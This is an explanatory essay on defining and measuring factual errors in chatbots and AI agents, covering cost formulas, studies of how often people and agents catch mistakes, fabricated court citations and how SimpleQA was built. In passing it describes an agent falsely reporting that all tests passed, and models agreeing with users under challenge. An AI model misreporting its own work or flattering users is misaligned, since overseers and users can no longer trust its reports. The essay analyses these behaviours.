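# Measuring factual error in conversational and agentic AI systems

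## What counts as a factual error, and how conversation differs from agentic work

A factual error is a false statement by an AI system about the world or about the material the system is working with. When a system acts as well as converses, for example by writing software, searching the web or booking travel, the term also covers a false assumption behind an action, as when it runs a command that relies on a file that does not exist.

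Two properties of an error affect almost every choice about how to measure it. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person or a program can tell that the output is wrong. Feedback delay is how much time passes, or how many further steps rely on the error, before something reveals it. A wrong train time is easy to check and is discovered the same day. A wrong threshold in a summary of medical guidelines may take a specialist to notice, and it can affect treatment for months before anyone does.

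### Basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a sequence of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes how developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large body of existing writing up to a cutoff date, including any errors and outdated information in it. Fine-tuning then shapes the model towards helpful answers. Its output is a plausible continuation rather than a verified record, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong.

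A tool is any program that a model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool and using the result to choose the next call. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A run is the full record of the messages, tool calls and results from one task.

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether an output contains an error. Judges of long answers often check each claim separately, where a claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, gives the example of a sentence about the Japanese empress's flag that makes one claim about a chrysanthemum design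 and another about a white background, either of which could be wrong alone.

Abstention means declining to answer, saying that one does not know, or stopping to ask. In November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the question "What does PGGB stand for?" to three chatbots. They got back a statistical method, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all wrong, where a request for context would have served better. The border of abstention needs a ruling of its own. Bang and colleagues instruct their judge to treat a request for clarification as abstaining, but a correction of the user's question as an answer. Such rulings matter because models differ so much in how often they decline. On short questions from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45%,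 but the Llama model refused 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. (Both models date from 2024.)

### False, unsupported, badly reasoned, or a lie

People use one word, hallucination, for several different faults. The plainest is a false statement: the world is not as the sentence describes it.

A statement is usually called grounded if an identifiable source supports it, which is different from being true. Suppose a user asks a system to summarise a press release about repairs to the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the summary mentions that the bridge opened in 1932. The date is correct, but if it isn't in the press release, the claim is ungrounded. A grounded claim can also be false. The answer key for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out,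 as Bang and colleagues point out. A system that repeated the answer key during that period would have had a source for a false statement.

A reasoning mistake is a faulty inference from correct information. For example, a system reads that a rent went from 800 to 1,000 a month and reports a rise of 20%. Both figures are correct and the source supports them, but the rise is 25%. The result is a false statement like any other. Sometimes two mistakes cancel out and the conclusion is true, so checking only the conclusion will miss them.

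A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to mislead. An agent might report in its closing message that all tests passed when the record of the run shows two failures. Anyone with the record can establish that this claim about the agent's own run is false, but whether it is a lie depends on what went on inside the model, which comparing outputs with a reference cannot determine. A count of factual errors therefore includes lies but does not distinguish them from other errors.

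### The dispute over definitions

Merriam-Webster's 2023 entry, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines hallucination in its everyday sense as a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm. Researchers have not settled on this definition. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, trace the term to a 2017 paper on generating text from data and find no agreed operational definition since. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources meant different things by the word.

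Bang and colleagues define hallucination by consistency with what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or is not supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt can neither support nor refute it. They treat factuality, which is correctness against the outside world, as a separate matter. They therefore do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data or has merely gone out of date. They argue that the two problems need different remedies, because teaching a model to refuse when uncertain makes it invent less but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult does add knowledge.

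Under this scheme, intrinsic errors are easy to count because the judge has the text, but extrinsic errors are hard to count because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species, so any description a model gives must be made up.

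In *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object to using Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data, because a model that contradicts a Wikipedia article may have learned the detail from another source. They define a hallucination by groundedness alone, as an output supported by neither the knowledge in the model's parameters nor the documents in the prompt. They exclude reasoning errors, the retrieval of irrelevant documents, and stale or skewed training data because, they argue, these reflect different abilities and need separate tests. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, by contrast, lists reasoning failures among the forms of hallucination.

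Nobody can look up a claim in a model's parameters, so Fan and colleagues have the model cite sources, then check that each source exists and contains what the model attributes to it. This makes a very large class of claims countable. The check is also stricter than their definition, because a true and well-known fact with a wrong citation fails even though the model's parameters may well support it.

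Kalai and colleagues avoid the argument. They take the set of all plausible texts and divide it into errors, E, and valid texts, V, without ruling on where the line falls. A model's error rate is then the probability that it produces a member of E:

err = p̂(E)

where p̂ is the model's probability distribution over texts. Take a question about someone's birthday, with the date in a fixed format. One date is correct, 364 are errors, and "I don't know" belongs with the valid responses. This is enough to prove things. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The set can hold errors of any origin, including miscounted letters in a word, which Fan and colleagues' exclusion of reasoning errors would probably rule out.

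The abstraction doesn't specify which texts count as errors, so whoever writes a benchmark's grading instructions has to decide. The abstraction is also coarse for long texts. When E contains every text with at least one falsehood, a report with one wrong date counts the same as a report with fifty.

Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that lacks qualifying language and that a competent human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. This definition applies to cases that no reference text covers, but using it takes an expert's time. It also excludes false statements that are hedged and includes true statements that lack an adequate source.

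The table applies the four definitions to the same outputs, with falsehoods as the set E for Kalai and colleagues.

| Output | Bang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception learned from the training data | Not counted | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| A true detail missing from the document to summarise | Counted (intrinsic) | Not counted if the model's parameters support it | Not counted | Counted if it has no adequate source |
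| An arithmetic slip | No explicit rule | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| An invented software function | Counted (extrinsic) | Counted | Counted | Counted |

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) offers a way to describe these differences. It argues that every definition assumes a reference for what is true, a view of what the model can observe, and a policy for conflicts between sources. The conflict policy is easy to forget. FaithEval, a test in Bang and colleagues' suite, gives a model passages that contradict common knowledge and marks an answer correct if it follows the passage, even though the answer is false. That policy makes sense for a test of faithfulness to documents but would make no sense for a test of factual accuracy.

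The best definition of factual error depends on who will use the measurement. A developer who wants to repair a model has good reason to separate claims the model invented from misconceptions it learned from its training data. That distinction does little for a user, who is misled just as much by a common misconception as by an invention. For measuring errors in use, it is more useful to check claims against both the facts about the world and the materials available to the system, and to measure groundedness separately.

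### Who reads the output, and what can expose a mistake

The same model can work in different settings, or deployment modes. A product may switch modes within one session, so a mode describes a particular use of the product rather than the product itself.

In conversation, the person who asked reads the answer and decides what to do with it. They often can't spot an error, because they asked about something they didn't know. Norman and colleagues describe voters who ask when early voting starts and get a wrong date. When the prompt also asked which clicks led from an official website to that date, the model gave a route through pages that do not exist. Asking again exposes some errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a chatbot asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation gave three different titles, all wrong. But repetition only exposes unstable guesses, and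 a misconception learned in training may well come back the same each time. Challenging the answer is also a poor check, because fine-tuning tends to make models agree with their users, so a changed answer may reflect the challenge more than the facts.

In conversation with search, the same reader also gets links, which make checking easier, but a working link shows only that the page exists. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model claims that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cites a real paper on SimpleQA, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time. Search also introduces errors from outside the model when the retrieved page is outdated or about something else.

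In agentic work, most of the output goes first to another program. The agent issues a command, a tool executes it, and the agent uses the result in its next step. Chrysos, Li and colleagues stress in *Agentic AI in the Wild* that such systems make sequences of decisions without continuous human oversight, in tasks such as booking travel or assisting research. A person often sees only the end product or a summary of it. Tools quickly expose some mistakes, but mainly those that make a command fail. For example, a booking site will reject a date that does not exist, but it will confirm a flight on the wrong day.

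### One false fact in three settings

Fan and colleagues give `pandas.read_jsonl` as an example of an invented function. Pandas is a widely used Python library for tabular data, and JSONL is a file format with one data record per line. The function does not exist, but its name sounds right because many pandas functions begin with `read_`.

A user asks a chatbot how to load such a file, and the answer contains the invented function. When the user runs the line in a program, Python stops with a message that pandas has no such attribute. The error is easy to verify and delays the user by a minute or two. This check depends on the user running the code, so a student who only copies the line into revision notes gets no error message.

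A coding agent writes the same line as part of a larger job. If it then runs the program, it sees the error message and may correct the call in its next step. The finished code is then sound, but the run still contains a false assumption, and whether that counts as an error depends on whether the judge grades the run or the result. The line may instead sit in a part of the program that no test executes, or inside an error handler that quietly returns an empty table. Then the tests pass, and the fault has no effect until the program tries to read a real file of that kind, when it will probably be harder to repair. The judge also needs context, because a project may define its own function called `read_jsonl`, and a call to that function is correct. Fan and colleagues therefore have their judge read a whole coding response instead of looking up each function call separately.

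In the last setting, a team asks a research agent which file format to use for its logs. The agent's report recommends JSONL, partly because "pandas reads it directly with `read_jsonl`", and links to the library's real documentation. That function doesn't exist, but the recommendation may still be sound because pandas can read JSONL through `read_json` with `lines=True`. The claim is never run as code, so it produces no error message. A reader could catch the mistake by searching the documentation, but the link makes that seem unnecessary. The team adopts the format and bases other decisions on it. The mistake surfaces only when a programmer writes the import step, and even then the programmer may not connect it with the report. A judge who grades only the recommendation might miss this error, which a judge who checks claims would mark.

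## Working out what an error costs in a given deployment

The invented function `read_jsonl` wasted about a minute of a chatbot user's time, but it did far more harm to the team that had relied on it. A developer can't tell whether a system is good enough for either use from a benchmark that subtracts the same number of points for both errors. The penalty has to be based on an estimate of how harmful a wrong answer is in the developer's own deployment.

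### A formula for the cost

It helps to measure everything in units of one correct answer, so that a correct answer is worth 1. If a correct answer saves a user ten minutes, an error that wastes half an hour costs 3. A wrong answer then has two possible outcomes. Either someone or something catches it and the user pays for the repair, or nobody catches it in time and the harm follows. The expected cost is

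C = c·r + (1 − c)·h

where c is the chance of catching the error, r is the cost of repairing it, including any work that needs redoing, and h is the harm if it goes uncaught.

Now let p be the chance that the answer is right. Answering gains 1 with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. If abstaining costs nothing, answering is the better choice when

p − (1 − p)·C > 0, which means p > C/(1 + C).

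The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A scoring rule that deducts L points for a wrong answer gives the same threshold with L in place of C, so C can be used directly as the error penalty.

The four cases below use invented numbers.

| Invented case | c | r | h | C | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a test runs at once | 0.95 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Chat answer that the user doesn't check | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.65 | 0.78 |
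| Agent's error, found many steps later | 0.95 | 4 | 5 | 4.05 | 0.80 |
| Irreversible action | any | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |

In the first row, C is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5, or 0.44, and t is 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31. A coding assistant should therefore offer a solution that has only one chance in three of working, because the expected loss from a failed attempt is small. The third row differs only in r. The error is just as likely to be found and would do just as much harm if it weren't, but it is found later, after other work has come to depend on it. If every dependent step adds 0.19 to the repair, twenty steps raise r from 0.2 to 4, and this delay alone raises the threshold from 0.31 to 0.80.

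The chat answer and the late agent error have nearly the same threshold, but they need different remedies. Almost all of the chat answer's C comes from errors that nobody catches, so doubling c to 0.6 reduces C to 2.3. For the agent, catching the last 5% of errors would only reduce C from 4.05 to 4, and finding errors sooner would help much more. In the last row, c makes no difference because discovering an irreversible mistake doesn't undo it.

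Abstaining often costs something too. An agent that stops to ask a question holds up the job, and a user who reads "I don't know" has to look elsewhere. If abstaining costs a, answering pays when p − (1 − p)·C > −a, and the threshold becomes

t = (C − a)/(1 + C).

When *a* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.68 for the chat answer but only to 0.93 for the irreversible action. For the tested code, it falls below zero, so any attempt is better than stopping to ask.

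Averaging c and h separately underestimates C when the errors that people miss are also the more harmful ones. Suppose half of a system's errors are obvious and half are subtle. Users always catch the obvious ones, which would otherwise do harm of 1, and never catch the subtle ones, which do harm of 9. If each repair costs 0.5, the true C is 4.75, but using the average catch rate of 0.5 and the average harm of 5 gives 2.75.

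### Verifiability and the price of checking

An output is easy to verify when it can be compared with something independent of the model and is specific enough for the comparison to reveal an error. Code meets both conditions. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes running code as fact checking that comes for free. Prose can't be run, so its readers need background knowledge, suspicion and some skill at looking things up.

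Some claims in a sentence can also be easier to verify than others. A search of court records shows in a minute or two whether a legal citation matches a real case, but somebody has to read the judgment to tell whether the case supports the lawyer's argument. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes legal mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A test that only looks up case names will miss the harmful arguments.

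The consultant John D. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, places tasks on a grid, with the cost of an error on the horizontal axis and the cost of validation on the vertical. Image generation is at the bottom left, because errors seldom matter and a glance is enough to find them. Text-to-speech is somewhere in the lower half. Someone has to listen to the audio, and how much a mispronunciation matters depends on what the audience expected. Code can fall anywhere on the grid. An experienced programmer who could have written it will usually find the faults, but a non-programmer who generates code for a safety-critical system is in the top right corner, where errors are serious and checking is hard. Cook advises reducing one cost or the other for tasks in that corner.

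The formula for C covers the horizontal axis but leaves out the price of the check. Let k be the cost of checking each answer, whether or not it turns out to be right. A correct answer is then worth 1 − k and a wrong one costs C + k, so

t = (C + k)/(1 + C).

For the earlier chat answer, if a check costing 0.2 raises c from 0.3 to 0.9, C falls from 3.65 to 0.95. The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.59, even after including the cost of the check.

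Checking saves 2.7 on each wrong answer, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.54 per answer for a system that is right 80% of the time, or less than 0.027 for one that is right 99% of the time. A sensible user of the more accurate system stops checking, and each remaining error then costs 3.65 again. A catch rate from one system may therefore not apply to a more accurate one.

At the other extreme, k can exceed the value of the answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI drafts of physicians' replies to patients with real replies, using 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. The drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary detail and left out relevant follow-up questions. Editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to a summary of the result by C4TBH, a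 research centre for technology and behavioural health. When that happens, t is above 1, and the draft would be justified only if it were accurate enough to need no checking.

### Feedback that misleads

A passing test is evidence only about what the test covers. Willison warns that code that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing, and that its tidy appearance encourages people to skip trying it out. If a team believes its tests catch 95% of errors but they catch only 60%, C in the first invented case is 2.12 instead of 0.44. The correct threshold is then 0.68, so a system tuned to 0.31 will guess far too often.

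Checking also fails when the source used for the check has the same origin as the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The copies appeared to confirm the citations but added no independent evidence. The same can happen less visibly when a search engine returns a web page that repeats a model's earlier output.

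Feedback can also indicate a failure that never happened. If a payment service times out, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that retries it could charge the customer twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout alone doesn't establish that an operation failed, and that blind retries can write the same data twice.

### How often people notice

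Biro and colleagues tested this with physicians in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before sending the replies. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes this design, and the medical reference service epocrates gives the results. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. If those counts refer to each error, c was between 0.25 and 0.35, about the value in the invented chat case. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe. The study was a small simulation with no real patients, so the figure is a rough guide, but the readers were professionals working in their own field.

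People who know less about a subject are probably worse at noticing errors in it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that computer engineering students most often noticed errors in coding and technical topics, which they knew, and tended to miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment with medical questions in which people who had access to an AI checked facts less and performed worse. It also cites work in which chatbot users were confident even when their accuracy was low, some of them because the answers "sounded reasonable".

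Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people come to accept a chatbot's errors. In their study, 77 people worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, and they could also use a search engine. The summary contained 11 planted errors and the travel advice contained 20. In the trip task, participants who kept more of the errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, some people paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

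Liu and colleagues score each participant on the summary and trip tasks by the share of planted errors left in the final text. One minus that share probably overestimates c, because participants can remove an error without noticing it. For example, a traveller who leaves a museum out of the itinerary for lack of time also leaves out its false ticket price.

Catching an error takes several steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). If 60% of users doubt a wrong answer, 60% of those check it, and 85% of the checks find the fault, c is only about 0.31, even though no single step looks bad. This product is a simplification because it leaves out people who reject an answer on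 instinct without checking it, but it does show where an intervention could act. The review's table of 18 studies marks six as examining verification and only two as examining scepticism, so for most of the studies, which step failed is unknown.

The interventions have had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues found that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, apparently by making answers easier to check. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors. An evaluator should therefore estimate c with the interface that users will see, and should not assume a higher value just because it includes a disclaimer.

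### How often agents correct themselves

Some of an agent's errors become apparent from how its environment responds. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this happens by annotating 1,259 runs of agents on computer and web tasks. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers then checked every annotation. In one run, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure city field, noticed the problem on the next step, and later reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

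The agents recovered without outside help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop and browser applications, and from 32.8% of 201 errors in a separate set of web tasks. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the web tasks used a different model and their records had no screenshots that could confirm a recovery. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents typically recognised an error within about one step, so the delay came mostly between recognition and repair, which took widely varying amounts of time.

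Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so these differences don't measure the effect of recovering. Still, an agent that fixes four errors out of five may be no closer to a usable result than one that fixes none, and an average value of c doesn't show this.

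Duan and colleagues count any incorrect state as an error, including a misplaced click or a pointless loop, so their catch rate covers agents' mistakes in general and is only a rough guide to the rate for false beliefs. Replacing the invented c of 0.95 with 0.55 raises C in the tested-code case from 0.44 to 2.36 and the threshold from 0.31 to 0.70. Newer models may do better. On tasks where all three models in the first set made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

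An error message doesn't guarantee a correction, either. Woo and colleagues studied what open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters do after a tool call fails. A model should retry after a dropped connection, correct the value if a field is empty, and tell the user if permission is refused. After a temporary failure, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did.

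The researchers then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a message in the user's turn that restated the failure and the appropriate next action. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures, this change raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those of 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that mixes visible failures with silently corrupted data. The catch rate therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and a harness that handles error messages well may not help with errors that produce no message.

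### Invented citations in court filings

Anyone can easily look up a case before citing it in a court filing. If nobody does, the error may not be found until the opposing lawyer or the judge looks up the case weeks later. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin told AFP, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that citations follow a fixed format that is easy to imitate and no lawyer knows every past case, so only looking one up reveals whether it exists.

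Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases from 12 countries in a note of 25 May. By the end of December there were 712, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and downloaded the records two days later. Of those 2,184, 1,492 were from the United States, including 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Dated entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of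 2026.

These numbers can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. They also undercount the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a case. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in late October, but it includes suspected cases. Part of the growth may reflect judges and opponents looking harder for errors.

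The database can't supply c or h, because every entry is an error that somebody caught. It does give some idea of r when an error is caught late. In 2026, a Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief. A law clerk had already caught others in the first draft, when fixing them would have taken a few minutes in a law library. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, filed the result without reading it, and was fined $1,000 and ordered to take a course, The Straits Times reports. Among the entries for American lawyers that list a sum, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though some of these sums include the other side's legal fees.

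What the lawyer does after discovering the error also affects the penalty. A Colorado lawyer found the problem before his hearing, said nothing to the court and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve. In another case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The consequences can therefore keep growing after the user discovers the error, so r should run until someone repairs it.

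An error can also harm people who never used the system. Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that invented citations waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. A law firm that sets C by its own expected fines will get a lower threshold than a court would choose for it. Anyone who publishes a value for C should state whose losses it includes.

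### Whether agents make errors dearer or cheaper

Chrysos and colleagues argue that the lack of continuous oversight makes hallucination a bigger problem in agents. Willison's argument about code suggests the opposite, because an agent that runs its own program can often correct a call to a method that doesn't exist before the user sees it. The programmer Chris Krycho accepts that point in his reply, *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, but considers less visible mistakes the real problem. Willison also says these mistakes happen all the time, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how reassuring they are.

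The formula makes it possible to say when each view holds. The unchecked chat answer costs 3.65. An agent that catches 95% of its errors, with the same harm of 5 from the rest, has a lower C as long as a repair costs less than about 3.6. With the 55% catch rate from Duan and colleagues, the limit drops to about 2.5, which still leaves room for most errors that come to light within a few steps. If an uncaught error does harm of 20, though, the missed 45% alone cost 9, and even free repairs can't make the agent's error the cheaper one. (These comparisons treat a correct result as worth the same in both modes. If a finished booking is worth ten correct chat answers, a loss of the same size counts for a tenth as much.)

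How much harm an error does depends mainly on whether it is caught before it takes effect. Willison is right about mistakes that stop a program while it is still easy to change, and Chrysos and colleagues are right about mistakes that pass through the tools without an error message and end in a payment, a deleted file or a published report. Woo and colleagues' evidence on silent corruption suggests that better error handling won't move many mistakes from the second group to the first. A single penalty for "agentic errors" would be too high for some steps and much too low for others, so it makes more sense to set separate penalties for reversible and irreversible steps.

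Many products now look things up before answering, which can raise the chance of a correct answer but doesn't remove errors. Some people argue for testing these products only with search switched on, on the grounds that a model's unaided mistakes no longer reach the user. But a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court in London, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

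For a product that always searches, a test with search is the right basis for estimating how often it errs and how often users catch its errors. Tests without search are still useful when a system decides whether to search, because a model that is confidently wrong may never run the search that would have corrected it.

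## Choosing the questions and tasks

C is the harm from each wrong answer, so the total harm also depends on how often a system gives one. The same model can be wrong on 1% of one set of questions and 60% of another. Multiplying C by the error rate gives a useful estimate only if the questions resemble the requests the system will receive.

### The uses to represent

A good starting point is a list of what people ask the system to do, with a rough count of each kind of request. For a product that is already running, usage logs provide this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, collected questions on subjects that many users had shown an interest in, which makes the set more like real use. It then dropped the questions that were easy for models, so the remaining set is less representative than the original collection.

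Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose the six domains in *AA-Omniscience* for their economic importance, their growing use of language models and their need for precise facts. Together, the domains account for 44% of US wages. Wages indicate where errors could be expensive, but they are a poor guide to what people ask, since a well-paid lawyer may use a chatbot mainly to shorten emails.

A random sample of requests can also contain too few of the costly ones. Suppose 5% of an agent's jobs end in a payment. A random sample of 200 jobs would include about ten of them, too few to estimate anything. The evaluator can test 100 payment jobs and 100 others, then weight the two error rates by how common each kind of job is:

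e = 0.05·e(payment) + 0.95·e(other)

If the agent gets 12% of payment jobs and 2% of the others wrong, e is 2.5%, whereas the unweighted average would be 7%.

A model's accuracy can depend on the form of a request as well as its subject. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to the same factual questions asked separately and as parts of longer queries. The answers often differed. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also varied with a question's position in the query, and right and wrong answers tended to come in streaks. Short questions are therefore a poor substitute for longer queries when testing a product that writes reports.

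### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected from AI trainers, people whose job is to write and label data for model developers. (Bang and colleagues describe the questions as generated by language models, but ChatGPT only flagged rule violations and tidied the grammar.)

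Each question had to have one answer that would not change over time. Trainers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" instead. The trainer who wrote the question supplied a link supporting the answer, and a second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. A question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

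As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the answer key on 56, according to the automatic grader. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grader was wrong about 15, and the third trainer had made a mistake or answered incompletely on 13. The other 28 exposed real faults, so Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015.

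This procedure catches careless answers better than it catches errors in the sources. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and a second website may just repeat Wikipedia.

### What the verified revision corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the original SimpleQA set was much less varied than its size suggested. It included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a third of the answers were dates. They suspect that the incentives of the trainers who wrote the questions caused this. Once a trainer had found a kind of question that models got wrong, writing more of the same was probably the quickest way to meet the requirements.

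Their revision reduced the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Start with the original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Correct or drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
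| Drop questions that all the leading models solve | 1,000 |

The 809 questions removed because of website restrictions were otherwise sound. Removing them respected the publishers' wishes, but it also left out some facts that appear on very few websites.

The revision also relaxed the answer key for numbers. The original grader required a match to the last significant figure, so it marked 8,333 UN volunteers wrong when the key was 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365 for that question but still requires exact answers for small counts. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

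Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguity or conflicting sources, far more than the original estimate of 3%. The gap is partly due to their using a broader test than Wei and colleagues, but their preference for difficult questions probably contributed too. When choosing between similar questions, they favoured those that three models had all answered incorrectly. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, so selecting difficult questions this way also tends to select faulty ones.

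Keeping only the questions that a model fails can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key. A model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly and gives answers that differ from all 30 wrong keys. If the test keeps only the model's 127 apparent failures, 24% of its questions will have a wrong key, up from 3%. Answer keys therefore need to be checked again after the difficulty filter.

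### Keeping the questions that models fail

SimpleQA's trainers could submit a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. For most of the collection, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the finished set incorrectly. That figure is not its error rate on people's factual questions, because the trainers had excluded questions that closely related models all answered correctly.

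To recover the error rate on all candidate questions, an evaluator needs to know how many the filter rejected, and how a model does on them. If k is the share of candidates that the test keeps,

e = k·e(kept) + (1 − k)·e(rejected)

Suppose a test keeps 10% of the candidate questions, and a model answers incorrectly on 60% of those kept and 1% of those rejected. Its error rate over all the candidates is 6.9%. The 60% is still useful for checking whether a new model has improved on hard questions, but it shouldn't be used to estimate harm.

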